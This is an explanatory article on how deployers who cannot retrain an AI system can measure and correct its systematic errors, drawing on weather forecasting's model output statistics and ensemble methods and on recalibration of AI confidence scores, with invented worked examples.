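# Can Downstream Users Learn and Correct the Systematic Errors of AI Systems?

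## Systematic error, random error and what a correction needs

Most people and organisations that use an artificial intelligence (AI) system did not build it and cannot retrain it. Some of the system's errors repeat, however, and users may be able to correct these. For example, if an assistant nearly always overestimates how long jobs will take, its users can compare old estimates with the hours the jobs took, work out the usual excess, and subtract it from the next estimate. A rule like this, which adjusts a finished output and leaves the model unchanged, is called a correction, or postprocessing in meteorology. Weather services have corrected their forecast models this way since the 1970s, at first with regression equations known as model output statistics. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues, 2020) describes such methods as key components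 of forecasting at many national services. It is less settled how far users can learn and correct the recurring errors of an AI system they cannot retrain.

### Who can see and change what

The developer trains the model, holds the training data and the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and can change both. A deployer, meaning a person or organisation that builds on a model someone else made, usually has neither. A hospital that buys software to flag urgent CT scans is a typical case. According to *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation* (2026), most commercial radiology systems let the buyer observe only inputs and outputs. The paper's method needs only that access. It sends several slightly altered copies of one scan through the same frozen model, collects a probability for each copy, and uses the results to improve the reported confidence.

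An overseer, such as an auditor or a supervisor who reads a sample of reports, checks an AI system's work or conduct but doesn't necessarily run the system. Overseers often see fewer outputs than the deployer does, and the main thing they can change is how much weight an output gets. But they may have the authority to obtain right answers, for instance by ordering a second reading of the scans.

EU law classifies users differently. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use, and a "downstream provider" as a firm that integrates a model into its own system, even if it also provides the model. A user's ability to correct errors depends more on their access than on their legal status.

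### Splitting the error

An error is the output minus the ground truth, the trusted answer for the same case. Its systematic part, or bias, recurs under conditions that a corrector can recognise, so the corrector can predict it. Random error is whatever stays unpredictable from everything the corrector can see. (Bias here is the statistician's word. It covers discrimination against a group of people, but also a thermometer that reads two degrees high.)

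In an invented example, an assistant overestimates the length of five jobs by 8, 12, 10, 14 and 6 hours. The mean error is 10 hours, so the obvious correction is to subtract 10 from every estimate.

| Job | Error (hours) | Squared | Error after correction | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 64 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 144 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 196 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 6 | 36 | −4 | 16 |
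| Mean | 10 | 108 | 0 | 8 |

Mean squared error falls from 108 to 8. The drop is exactly 10², and it would be the square of the mean error for any set of numbers. Write each error as the mean error plus a deviation from it. Squaring gives the squared mean, the squared deviation, and a cross term equal to twice the mean times the deviation. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the cross term vanishes in the average, which leaves

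mean squared error = bias² + variance

where the variance is the average squared deviation. Here 108 = 100 + 8. Subtracting a constant can remove the first term and cannot touch the second.

The 8 slightly understates the squared error to expect on a new job, because the same five jobs were used to estimate the correction of 10 and to test it. On a sixth job, the result would also include the error in that estimate. If the jobs are independent draws from one stable distribution, the standard estimate of the variance is 40/4 = 10, and the expected squared error on a new job is 10 + 10/5 = 12.

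The line between systematic and random error depends on what the corrector knows, so the remaining 8 is not random in any absolute sense. Suppose jobs 2 and 4 both involved an outside contractor. Their mean error is 13, and that of the other three is 8. Subtracting each group's mean from its errors reduces the mean squared error from 8 to 2. With only five jobs, such a pattern could easily be luck, and anyone who tries enough conditions will find one that seems to work.

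*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proves the same identity separately for each condition. For cases of one kind, whose true values have mean μ and variance v, a fixed guess e has expected squared error v + (μ − e)². The best guess is μ, which leaves an error of v. No predictor, human or machine, can do better than this, but finer conditions, such as the contractor, can lower v.

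Even in a mature system, the predictable share of the error can be large enough to be worth correcting. *Statistical modelling of 2m temperature and 10m wind speed forecast errors*, a memo from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, models the bias first and treats the remaining error as random. Correcting biases that depended on the situation cut the root-mean-square error by 10 to 15%. This is equivalent to cutting the mean squared error by 19 to 28%, so that share of it had been predictable.

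Language models add another source of randomness, since the same question can get a different answer each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split the errors of fixed models into bias and variance across repeated runs, generally with at least 30 runs per question. For o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, they averaged the outputs of up to 32 runs on a set of hard science questions. The variance fell in proportion to one over the number of runs, while the bias did not change. A deployer can therefore reduce run-to-run noise without ground truth by averaging more runs, but correcting bias requires ground truth because bias is defined relative to a target.

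However, they measure bias on each question separately. A model that gives the same wrong answer to one chemistry question in all 30 runs is biased on that question, but a deployer without the answer key can correct the error only if it belongs to a recognisable kind. Otherwise the error is random from the deployer's point of view, even though it repeats in every run.

In one narrow case, a logical check can reveal errors without the correct answers. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether models' probability judgements obey the law of total probability, under which the probability of an event must equal the sum of its probabilities in each possible circumstance, weighted by how likely each circumstance is. A departure from this law is an error whatever the facts are. The study words some questions in three ways, which separates departures that scatter around zero from those that persist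 under every wording. A persistent departure proves there is a fault, but a user can't tell from it which of the probabilities to change.

### Opposite errors that cancel

An AI system can have an average bias of zero and still make systematic errors that can be corrected. Suppose the invented assistant overestimates every short job by 10 hours and underestimates every long job by 10, with equal numbers of each. Its mean error is zero, so subtracting the mean error leaves the mean squared error at 100. Taking 10 hours off the short-job estimates and adding 10 to the long-job estimates would remove the whole error. Statisticians call it conditional bias when estimates are too high for one kind of case and too low for another. The entry on mean error in the US National Weather Service's *Glossary of Forecast Verification Metrics* includes a warning that compensating errors can produce a perfect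 score.

AI systems show the pattern too. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for it in the stated confidence of twelve language models on four benchmarks, which gave 48 combinations of model and benchmark. They trained a small network to place inputs with similar confidence errors near one another, then averaged the errors within each neighbourhood. In 18 of the combinations, the calibration error (roughly, the gap between confidence and actual success) was at least six percentage points worse in the worst region than overall, and that region held 41% of the test cases on average. Corrections based only on the confidence score reduced the overall calibration error but often increased it where the model had been well calibrated. The twelve were base models, without the further training that makes a chat assistant, so the size of the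 effect in commercial products may differ.

A condition is useful for correcting errors only if the user can observe it before knowing the true value. In a research note on productivity, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's time estimates with tracked times for 1,000 software tasks. The model overestimated short tasks, underestimated long ones and tended to overestimate overall. Part of the difference between short and long tasks, which looks like a conditional bias, would appear in any honest estimate made from a brief task description. Even the best possible estimates would be too high on average for tasks that turned out short, because the descriptions did not reveal how short they would be. A deployer learns a task's true length only afterwards, so cannot use it to decide how to correct the estimate.

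Users can base a correction on a label that exists beforehand. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models to predict how long they themselves would need for 68 tasks. A small open model, OLMo3-7B, estimated 1.79 times the actual duration on tasks labelled easy and 0.39 times on tasks labelled very hard. If these ratios held on more tasks, a user could correct the model's estimates by dividing each one by the ratio for its task's label.

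### What has to be in place

Someone fitting a correction needs a calibration set, a collection of past cases with both the system's output and the ground truth. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of methods for correcting probabilities, describes the usual procedure. They keep the calibration set separate from the model's training data and use it to learn a function from raw outputs to better ones. They keep the function simple because the set is usually small and a flexible function would fit its noise. This procedure leads to four requirements.

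Correcting an AI's systematic errors requires an archive of its outputs and of any variables the user may later want to condition the correction on. A firm that discards an AI's estimates after acting on them cannot fit a correction to them. Even simple weather corrections depend on a database of past forecasts to compare with observations, as *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing* (2019) points out.

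A correction needs ground truth for the same cases the system judged, and AI work often has little of it. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compared a language model's time estimates with 34 human estimates. The model's were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones. But the human figures were not measured times, and in Anthropic's comparison developers' own estimates correlated only moderately with tracked time (0.67 on a logarithmic scale). By contrast, *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019) fitted its rainfall corrections on about 2,500 to 3,000 days of forecasts for Frankfurt, Brussels and Zurich, and 1,500 for London Heathrow.

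The model must also stay the same. If the assistant's next version had no bias, subtracting 10 hours would introduce a bias of 10 hours. This kind of change in outputs on the same inputs is called a version shift.

A correction also requires future cases to resemble past ones. Most weather corrections assume a stable relationship between forecast and observation, as *Isotonic Distributional Regression* notes. With AI, that relationship can change from one task to the next. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro how long human experts would need for various tasks. On a set of computer-security challenges, both models got the order roughly right but consistently overestimated the times. On a set of software repairs, their estimates fell within a narrow range and barely separated the longer jobs. Dividing the estimates by a constant would help with the security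 challenges but do little for the repairs.

### One output, a probability or an average

How much a correction helps also depends on what the user wants to get right. After the subtraction, a single output still has all of its random error, so the invented assistant is still typically off by about three hours (the square root of 8 is 2.8). Rescaling doesn't change the order of the estimates, so it can't raise the rank correlation of 0.44 between Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates and the tracked times in Anthropic's test.

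A single day's weather cannot refute a 70% forecast of rain, because the forecast allows for both rain and no rain. Whoever corrects the system has to collect many cases where it gave a probability of 70% and count how often the event happened. If it happened 60% of the time, the recalibrated figure is 60%. Recalibration doesn't make any single answer right, but it helps users decide which answers to double-check.

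Averaging over many outputs cancels most of the random error but none of the bias. The expected squared error of an average over n independent cases is bias² + variance/n. Suppose the assistant's bias is 10 and its variance is also 10. The average over 100 jobs then has an expected squared error of 100.1, nearly all of it from bias. Subtracting a bias estimated from five other jobs reduces this to 2.1, most of which comes from estimating the bias on so few jobs. Conditional biases may also cancel in an average, but only while the mix of cases stays the same. In the earlier example, if short jobs rose from half to four-fifths of the total, the estimates would go from correct on average to 6 hours too high.

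### Grounds for hope and for doubt

The optimistic argument rests on a comparison with people. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, the behavioural scientist Sendhil Mullainathan (2019) compares two of his own studies. In the first, he and Marianne Bertrand sent employers fictitious résumés and found that a white-sounding name raised callbacks by 50%. The work took months, with faxed applications and rented voicemail, and they still could not tell which firms were at fault. In the second, he and colleagues examined an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. They could in effect test its decisions on patients hundreds of thousands of times and measure how the results differed by race. The algorithm rated black patients as lower risk than equally sick white patients, and removing the bias would have more than doubled the number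 of black patients who received extra help.

His argument about measurement applies directly to deployers, who can also question a machine as often as they can pay for it. Some AI errors are regular enough to make this worthwhile. In Garikaparthi's test, GPT-5's median estimate of its own working time was about six times too long. His argument about repair applies less well. The remedy in the health case was to rebuild the algorithm, and the manufacturer and the researchers each prototyped a new version. The original algorithm predicted the wrong target, medical spending as a stand-in for sickness, so a hospital that checked its scores against later spending would have been using the wrong ground truth. Mullainathan himself said the promise depended on "proper regulation", with stored data and trained auditors, and that this did not exist.

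The column met "plenty of resistance", Axios reported in *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019), and some critics held that AI had no place in certain high-stakes decisions. For downstream users, the more practical doubts are that models change and that there may be no true values to check their outputs against. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) describes an attempt to stop a system from intervening too often by rewording its instructions. The system then intervened too rarely, and the paper warns that such tuning has to start again with every model update. A rule fitted to outcomes gives finer control than a reworded prompt, but it too depends on the model it was fitted to. Anthropic had Claude estimate time savings for 100,000 real conversations, on subjects from law to cooking, but had tracked times to check the estimates against only for software. Weather services know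 the problem of changing models well, but they usually have true values to compare with, because they can soon check each forecast against a thermometer.

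## How weather services correct their forecast models

A numerical weather model starts from the present state of the atmosphere and uses the equations of physics to calculate its future state at points on a grid. Most people want something more local, such as tonight's low temperature at the airport. In the mid-1960s, the main American model had grid points about 340 km apart over the United States and forecast winds and pressure patterns, but not temperatures at ground level. Current models forecast those temperatures, but with errors that recur at particular places. Kalnay's *Postprocessing of Numerical Model Output to Obtain Station Weather Forecasts* attributes these errors partly to the fact that the model represents the real terrain poorly.

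Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry of the US weather service set out the standard remedy, model output statistics (MOS), in 1972. Their laboratory developed forecast products, while a separate centre built and ran the national models (Dallavalle, 2020, *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service*). They were in much the same position as an AI deployer, who also relies on a model built by others.

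### From an archive to an equation

MOS needs an archive of past forecasts. At first Glahn's group had none for the national model, which was changing too fast to supply a long, consistent record. Glahn (2020) recalls in *Operational NWP Postprocessing* that they built a small model of their own, ran it daily and stored the results. In June 1968, with only a few months of data, they issued the first MOS product, a surface wind forecast for 105 stations in the eastern United States. They began archiving the national model's forecasts the next year.

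The developers then pair each archived forecast with what the station observed at the hour in question. Annett, Glahn and Lowry (1972), in *The use of model output statistics (MOS) to estimate daily maximum temperatures*, for example, matched observed maximum temperatures with variables from both the small model and the national one. A regression turns the pairs into an equation:

Y = a₀ + a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + aₖXₖ

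Y is the corrected forecast. The Xs, called predictors, are mostly the model's own forecasts for the station, but they can include recent observations and the time of year. The regression gives the coefficients a₀ to aₖ that minimize the mean squared difference between Y and the observations over the archive. Y can also be something the model doesn't forecast, such as visibility.

Developers usually have more candidate predictors than the data can support, so they add them one at a time. They start with the predictor that reduces the error most on its own, then add whichever reduces it most in combination with those already chosen. They stop at a set number, or when the next predictor would reduce the error too little. For maximum temperature, Glahn and Lowry settled on ten.

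Ideally, each combination of station, season and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made) has its own equation. Forecast errors differ between a valley and a hilltop, a model may be too warm only in winter, and a three-day forecast is less reliable than a one-day forecast. But dividing the data this way leaves fewer cases for fitting each equation. Dallavalle reports that about 200 cases per station were enough for wind. The sample for rain was too small, so Glahn and Lowry pooled all the stations into one equation. Each station still got its own forecast because the predictors had different values there.

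The first temperature equations had biases that varied from month to month, even within a season. Adding the sine and cosine of the day of the year as predictors removed most of these biases. The developers also needed a separate equation for wind speed, because speeds calculated from corrected forecasts of the eastward and northward components were too low on average.

Forecasters use an equation by putting the latest model output into it. The same method can give probabilities. If Y is 1 when rain fell and 0 when it did not, the regression estimates how often rain follows forecasts like today's, although a linear equation sometimes gives values below 0 or above 1. In a one-year test, MOS rain probabilities were better than those prepared by hand at the national centre, and beyond the first forecast period they roughly matched those of local forecasters. In January 1972, the MOS probabilities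 replaced the national centre's hand-prepared ones.

MOS does more than correct average bias. Kalnay points out that at long lead times, when the model has no skill left, its forecasts still vary as much as the weather does, but independently of it. If the weather has variance σ², the expected squared error of such a forecast is 2σ² plus the square of the bias. A regression on the same forecasts gives them a weight near zero and so predicts roughly the long-run average, which has an expected squared error of σ². MOS can therefore halve the mean squared error even when the average bias is zero. The error it removes is a conditional bias, because forecasts of unusual warmth are too warm on average and forecasts of unusual cold are too cold.

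### Clear and cloudy nights

An invented example shows how one equation can make different corrections in different conditions. A model forecasts the overnight low at a station in a valley. On clear nights, cold air collects in the valley, which is too small for the model's grid to represent, so the forecast is too warm. On overcast nights, the forecast is slightly too cold. The archive covers six nights and codes the model's cloud forecast as 0 for clear and 1 for overcast.

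| Forecast low (°C) | Forecast cloud | Observed low (°C) | Error (°C) | Error after MOS (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | −2 | −1 |
| 6 | 1 | 6.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Least squares gives

corrected low = −3 + 1 × (forecast low) + 4 × (forecast cloud)

If the model forecasts a low of 5 °C tonight, the equation corrects it to 2 °C when the forecast sky is clear and to 6 °C when it is overcast. When the forecast is for half the sky to be covered, the equation gives 4 °C, although the archive contains no such night.

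The raw forecasts have a mean error of 1 °C and a mean squared error of 5.5. Subtracting the mean error from every forecast reduces the mean squared error only to 4.5, because the errors on clear and overcast nights have opposite signs. The regression reduces it to 0.5. As with the five jobs earlier, that figure is too low, because the same nights were used to fit the correction and to test it. For a better check, Kalnay recommends setting aside a tenth of the archive, fitting the equation to the rest, testing it on the part set aside, and repeating with a different tenth each time.

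The regression found this pattern only because cloud was one of the predictors. *What is MOS?*, a guide from NOAA, the US weather service's parent agency, states that MOS corrects neither errors tied to particular weather patterns nor the effects of unusual climatic conditions.

### Perfect prog

The cloud variable in the example is the model's forecast of cloud, which may be wrong. An older method, perfect prog (short for "perfect prognosis"), fits the equation to observed conditions instead. For example, developers relate observed cloud to observed temperature, then put the model's forecast of cloud into the equation as though it were perfect.

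In the 1940s, William Klein of the US Weather Bureau related five-day winter rainfall in the Tennessee Valley to maps of the air pressure pattern over the same five days, as Glahn recounts. On new data, this method gave the right rainfall category about two-thirds of the time with observed maps, but only about a quarter of the time with maps that forecasters had drawn in advance. The results with forecast maps were worse than an official forecaster's own predictions.

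Some of that loss was unavoidable, because no equation can recover information that a forecast map lacks. But perfect prog adds an error of its own by giving an imperfect forecast too much weight. Suppose clear nights at a station are 8 °C colder than overcast ones, the two are equally common, and the model's cloud forecast is right three times in four. A quarter of the nights forecast to be clear then turn out overcast, and a quarter of those forecast to be overcast turn out clear. As a result, nights forecast to be clear are on average only 4 °C colder than nights forecast to be overcast. A perfect prog equation has a coefficient of 8 for cloud, while a MOS equation, which is fitted to the forecasts, has a coefficient of 4. The perfect prog forecasts are on average 2 °C too cold after a clear forecast and 2 °C too warm after an overcast one, which adds 4 to their mean squared error. Perfect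 prog would also pass on any constant bias in the model.

Glahn told a conference in 1968 that MOS "builds in the biases and inaccuracies of the numerical model". He added that this required a history of forecasts from a model that had changed little. That requirement became harder to meet as weather services upgraded their models more often. Perfect prog needs no archive of forecasts, so its developers can use decades of observations. It can also benefit from a better model immediately. When the weather service switched Klein's temperature equations to a newer model in March 1970, the forecasts became about as accurate as human ones, with no change to the equations. According to Dallavalle, early MOS forecasts of maximum temperature were only about as good as Klein's and less accurate than the official ones.

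AI deployers can make the same mistake as forecasters who use perfect prog. A hospital might estimate how the symptoms in doctors' records relate to length of stay, then apply the result to symptoms that an AI has extracted from patients' messages. If the AI makes errors in extracting the symptoms, the hospital will give them the wrong weight. It would do better to estimate how the AI's own extractions relate to length of stay.

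### Correcting the spread as well as the mean

Since the 1990s, weather services have also run each model several times from slightly different starting conditions to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. The forecasts should be close together when the weather is easy to predict and far apart when it is not, but they are usually too close together, so an ensemble tends to be overconfident.

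Ensemble MOS corrects both the central forecast and the spread. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, replace the ensemble with a normal distribution:

N(a + b₁X₁ + … + bₘXₘ, c + dS²)

X₁ to Xₘ are the forecasts of the m members, and S² is the variance among them. The first expression gives the mean of the corrected forecast, using a regression much like ordinary MOS, and the second gives its variance. The constant c adds uncertainty that the ensemble misses, and d determines how much the corrected variance depends on disagreement among members. With invented values of c = 4 and d = 1, a night with S² = 1 would get a variance of 5, or a standard deviation of 2.2 °C. A more unsettled night with S² = 12 would get a standard deviation of 4 °C. If disagreement had no relation to the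 size of past errors, the fitted d would be close to zero.

They choose the coefficients that minimise the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) on past cases. This score measures how far the whole forecast distribution is from what happened. For a single-number forecast, it equals the absolute error.

They tested the method on 48-hour forecasts for the Pacific Northwest in spring 2000, using five ensemble members and the most recent 40 days of data. If the observation behaved like a sixth member, it would be equally likely to take any of the six places in the ranking. Four of those places lie between the lowest and highest forecasts, so the observation should fall within the ensemble's range two-thirds of the time.

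| | Raw ensemble | Each member bias-corrected | Ensemble MOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature: observations inside the 66⅔% interval | 28.7% | 31.1% | 68.6% |
| Air pressure: observations inside the 66⅔% interval | 53.9% | 40.7% | 65.9% |
| Temperature: root-mean-square error of the central forecast | 3.18 °C | 2.95 °C | 2.91 °C |

Bias correction accounted for most of the improvement in the central temperature forecast but hardly improved the intervals. For air pressure, it made the intervals worse, because correcting each ensemble member towards the same observations drew the members closer together. The temperature intervals from ensemble MOS were more than twice as wide as the raw ones. Users of any overconfident system face the same trade-off, since a reliable interval may be much wider than the one it replaces.

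Gneiting and colleagues also compared training periods of 19 to 62 days for air pressure. The error fell sharply as the period approached 30 days, stayed about level until 45, and then rose slowly, presumably because the model's biases changed with the season.

### A test of whether MOS was still needed

By 2003 the raw forecasts were much better than in 1972, and Neilley and Hanson, two meteorologists at a private forecasting company, asked in *Are Model Output Statistics Still Needed?* whether regression was still worthwhile. They split the MOS forecast into three parts: the raw model forecast, a constant that removes its mean error, and a regression that predicts the remaining error from conditions such as cloud or wind. They used forecasts from the main American global model for 80 large US cities, one to eight days ahead. They fitted the corrections on the first 100 days of data, beginning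 in January 2003, and tested them on the following 50 or so.

| Root-mean-square error, days 1–8 | Temperature (°C) | Probability of rain | Wind speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw forecast | 2.96 | 0.44 | 2.14 |
| Mean bias removed | 2.76 | 0.44 | 2.24 |
| Mean bias removed, plus regression | 3.99 | 0.49 | 1.93 |
| Full regression, as in ordinary MOS | 3.13 | not available | not available |

For temperature, subtracting one constant, the mean error, worked best, and full regression was worse than no correction. The third row includes any regression that passed a loose test of fit on the training data. With a strict test, few regressions passed and the error returned to about 2.76 °C. For wind speed, regression reduced the error by about a tenth, while subtracting the mean error increased it. Subtracting the mean error always helps on the data used to calculate it, but the wind bias of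 the first 100 days evidently did not persist into the next 50.

They suggest that the systematic part of the error had shrunk faster than the random part. Some random error comes from outside the model, for instance from faulty observations, so a better model doesn't reduce it. As the systematic error shrinks, it becomes harder to detect among the random errors, and developers need more data to estimate it or must accept a smaller gain from correcting it. This gain may also shrink in other fields as their models improve.

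The experiment gives only limited support to this explanation, as Neilley and Hanson partly acknowledge. With about 35 candidate predictors and 100 days of data, a regression can easily fit noise. The weather service normally used much longer samples, but it was unclear whether these would have helped, because the older data would have come from older versions of the model. The test also left out long-run averages for the time of year, which official MOS equations often include and which reduce errors in forecasts many days ahead. Full regression gave the best temperature forecasts of the main methods only for day two, with an error of 2.28 °C against 2.34 °C for removing the mean bias. The change of season may have contributed to the poor results at longer lead times, since a regression fitted to winter and early spring would have pulled later forecasts towards temperatures that were too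 low.

The wind result may partly reflect how the researchers prepared the forecasts before the test. They had already adjusted the raw temperatures for each station's elevation and put the rain forecasts through a simple formula. They made no such adjustment to wind speed, so there may have been more systematic error left for the regression to correct.

Regression did far better in an earlier comparison that Kalnay reports, for 24-hour temperature forecasts at eight US stations in July and August 1997. The raw error was 5.36 °C, and MOS, with more than ten predictors and several years of training data, reduced it to 2.29 °C. A much simpler regression that used only the model's temperature forecast and updated its coefficients daily reduced it to 3.07 °C, which is about four-fifths of the reduction in mean squared error that MOS achieved. A user with little data might therefore start with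 a correction that has one or two coefficients, and add conditions only if they reduce the error on cases not used for fitting.

### Correcting AI weather models

AI weather models are neural networks that predict the next state of the atmosphere from patterns in decades of weather data, instead of solving physical equations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run one, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), operationally since February 2025. Training favors predictions in the middle of the range of possible outcomes, so these models' maps tend to be too smooth. Errors can also accumulate because each forecast step starts from the one before.

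The Australian Bureau of Meteorology tested whether its existing correction system, IMPROVER, would work on AIFS without changes. *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts* (Trotta, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of applying it to AIFS and to two physics-based products from the European Centre, a single high-resolution forecast and an ensemble. The Bureau checked temperature, dew point (a measure of humidity) and wind speed at 569 Australian weather stations over about 16 weeks in 2024. The correction improved AIFS about as much as the physics-based models. In some cases, a corrected forecast was as accurate as an uncorrected one with a lead time more than a day shorter.

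IMPROVER estimates the bias separately for each grid point and lead time from the previous 30 days, and subtracts it from the new forecast. The window moves forward each day, so the correction follows the seasons, and it needs only a month of archived forecasts. A short window also makes the estimate noisier. If the random part of the daily error has a standard deviation of 2 °C and the days are independent, the estimated bias has a standard error of 2/√30, or about 0.4 °C. A second step recalibrates the probability of exceeding each threshold, such as a wind speed, using the past month's forecasts sorted into seven groups. The system pools all grid points here because a single point would have too few cases in each group.

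Some bias remained after correction, mainly because of the reference data. IMPROVER compares forecasts with an analysis, which is a gridded estimate of the actual weather, while the researchers judged the results against thermometers and other instruments at the stations. The analysis has its own biases. If it is half a degree too warm at some location, a forecast corrected to match it perfectly will also be half a degree too warm there. Likewise, a deployer who corrects an AI's output towards a biased human reviewer's judgements will reproduce the reviewer's bias, and testing against the same reviewer will not reveal it.

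The remaining bias also changed with lead time, although IMPROVER corrects each lead time separately. Trotta and colleagues suggest that delay may be the reason. The Bureau has to wait ten days to check a ten-day forecast, so the middle of the 30-day window is roughly 25 days before the new forecast. For a one-day forecast, it is about 16 days before. The season, and the bias with it, may have changed more over the longer gap.

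Averaging the corrected forecasts with suitable weights improved accuracy further. Adding AIFS to a blend of the two physics-based models made the blend significantly more accurate, even where AIFS was not the best single model. The test did not cover the Australian summer.

The European Centre's AI ensemble became operational in July 2025. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, applied ensemble MOS to its wind speed forecasts and to those of the physics-based ensemble at 9,246 stations around the world. They fitted a separate equation for each station and lead time, using the previous 60 days of data because 30 days gave unstable results for forecasts more than ten days ahead. They used a normal distribution cut off at zero, since wind speed cannot be negative.

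Before correction, the AI ensemble's CRPS was about 4% worse than that of the physics-based ensemble, and both were worse than a simple reference forecast built from each station's 50 most recent observations. After correction, both were significantly better than this reference up to 11 days ahead, and the difference between them was significant mostly in the first four days. Much of the AI model's disadvantage was systematic error that a user could remove. Some of it may have come from the model's coarser grid, which has points about 30 km apart, compared with 9 km for the physics-based model. Correction substantially reduced the bias and overconfidence of both ensembles but did not eliminate these errors. The evaluation covered only September to November 2025, and the European Centre upgraded both models in May 2026.

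Other methods make fewer assumptions about the shape of the errors. Conformal prediction adjusts the ends of a forecast interval so that it would have contained the required share of past observations. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) applies it to the European Centre's AI ensemble, Google DeepMind's GenCast, and NeuralGCM, which combines physics with machine learning. The method needs only the forecast intervals and past observations, so it works the same way for all three. The paper uses ensemble MOS as a baseline.

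More complex corrections are not always better. Lakatos (2026), in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*, used ten years of physics-based forecasts for Germany to compare versions of ensemble MOS with three kinds of neural network. Some test stations had supplied no observations for fitting, so their corrections had to rely on data from other places. Most corrections improved on the raw ensemble, but no method was best on every measure for both temperature and wind at both kinds of station.

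## Correcting an AI's stated confidence

Ensemble MOS widens an overconfident weather forecast. A deployer can do much the same for an AI system that gives a probability with its output. The probability may be the chance that an answer is right, or the chance of a future event such as an election result.

A system is calibrated if a share p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. To check this, a deployer sorts past answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots the results, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical. Points lie on the diagonal where the system is calibrated, below it where the system is overconfident, and above it where the system is underconfident.

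Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |pₖ − oₖ|

Bin k contains nₖ of the N cases, with an average confidence of pₖ and a fraction oₖ of correct answers. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 75 right, and answers another 100 with 50% confidence and gets 50 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and zero. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin, so it is 7.5 points.

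*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that the ECE depends on how the analyst draws the bins and is biased in small samples. In a bin of 100 cases with a true success rate of 75%, chance alone typically moves the observed share by about four points, so even a perfectly calibrated system would show an ECE of around three points. The paper also distinguishes the probabilities a language model assigns to its words from the confidence it expresses in its answer, since one can be well calibrated when the other is not. Many commercial models expose only the text, so this section is mostly about expressed confidence.

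### Three ways to recalibrate

Recalibration replaces a stated probability p with a corrected one, q. Two of the standard methods work on the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because any log-odds value converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. The linear equations of early MOS could produce values outside that range.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number, T:

log-odds(q) = log-odds(p) / T

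Setting T = 2 halves the log-odds, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A stated 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. By the same rule, 99% becomes about 91% and 50% stays at 50%. This is exactly the correction that the invented assistant needs. A T below 1 moves probabilities away from 50% instead.

Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999, has two coefficients:

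log-odds(q) = a + b × log-odds(p)

The slope b corresponds to 1/T, and the intercept a moves every probability in the same direction. A system that is right only 30% of the time when its stated confidence is 50% needs an intercept, because temperature scaling leaves 50% unchanged.

Isotonic regression assumes no formula. It fits the step function that minimises the squared error on the calibration set, requiring only that a higher stated probability never gets a lower corrected one. Suppose an AI gives equal numbers of answers at confidences of 60%, 70% and 80%, and the shares that are right are 50%, 70% and 60% respectively. The method corrects the 60% confidence to 50%, and both the 70% and 80% confidences to 65%.

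A few hundred cases are often enough to estimate one or two coefficients, provided they include plenty of both right and wrong answers. A thousand answers with only ten mistakes provide little information about how often the system is wrong. Isotonic regression needs more data because it can add a step wherever the data appear to have one. If the five most confident answers in a small calibration set all happen to be right, it will assign 100% to every later answer in that range. A common rule of thumb is to prefer Platt scaling below about 1,000 cases. With more data, isotonic regression can fit patterns that Platt scaling cannot, such as overconfidence only in the middle of the range.

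### Adapting a purchased risk model

Hospitals face the same problem when they buy a model that predicts, for example, which patients will be readmitted within 30 days. The developer fitted the model to other patients, who may have been sicker. Clinical statisticians commonly advise updating such a model in stages, starting with the change that needs the least data.

The hospital first estimates only the intercept and leaves the slope at 1. Suppose its records show that the true odds of readmission are half the predicted odds. The intercept is then −ln 2, or −0.69, which lowers a predicted risk of 20% to 11% and one of 50% to 33%. With 1,000 patients and 100 readmissions, the standard error of the intercept is roughly 0.1, or about one percentage point for a patient with a 10% risk.

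After this shift, the average is right, but the predictions may still be too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. This often happens when the developer's model has fitted noise in its original data. A slope below 1 brings the predictions closer together. When the hospital uses both the shift and the slope, it is doing Platt scaling.

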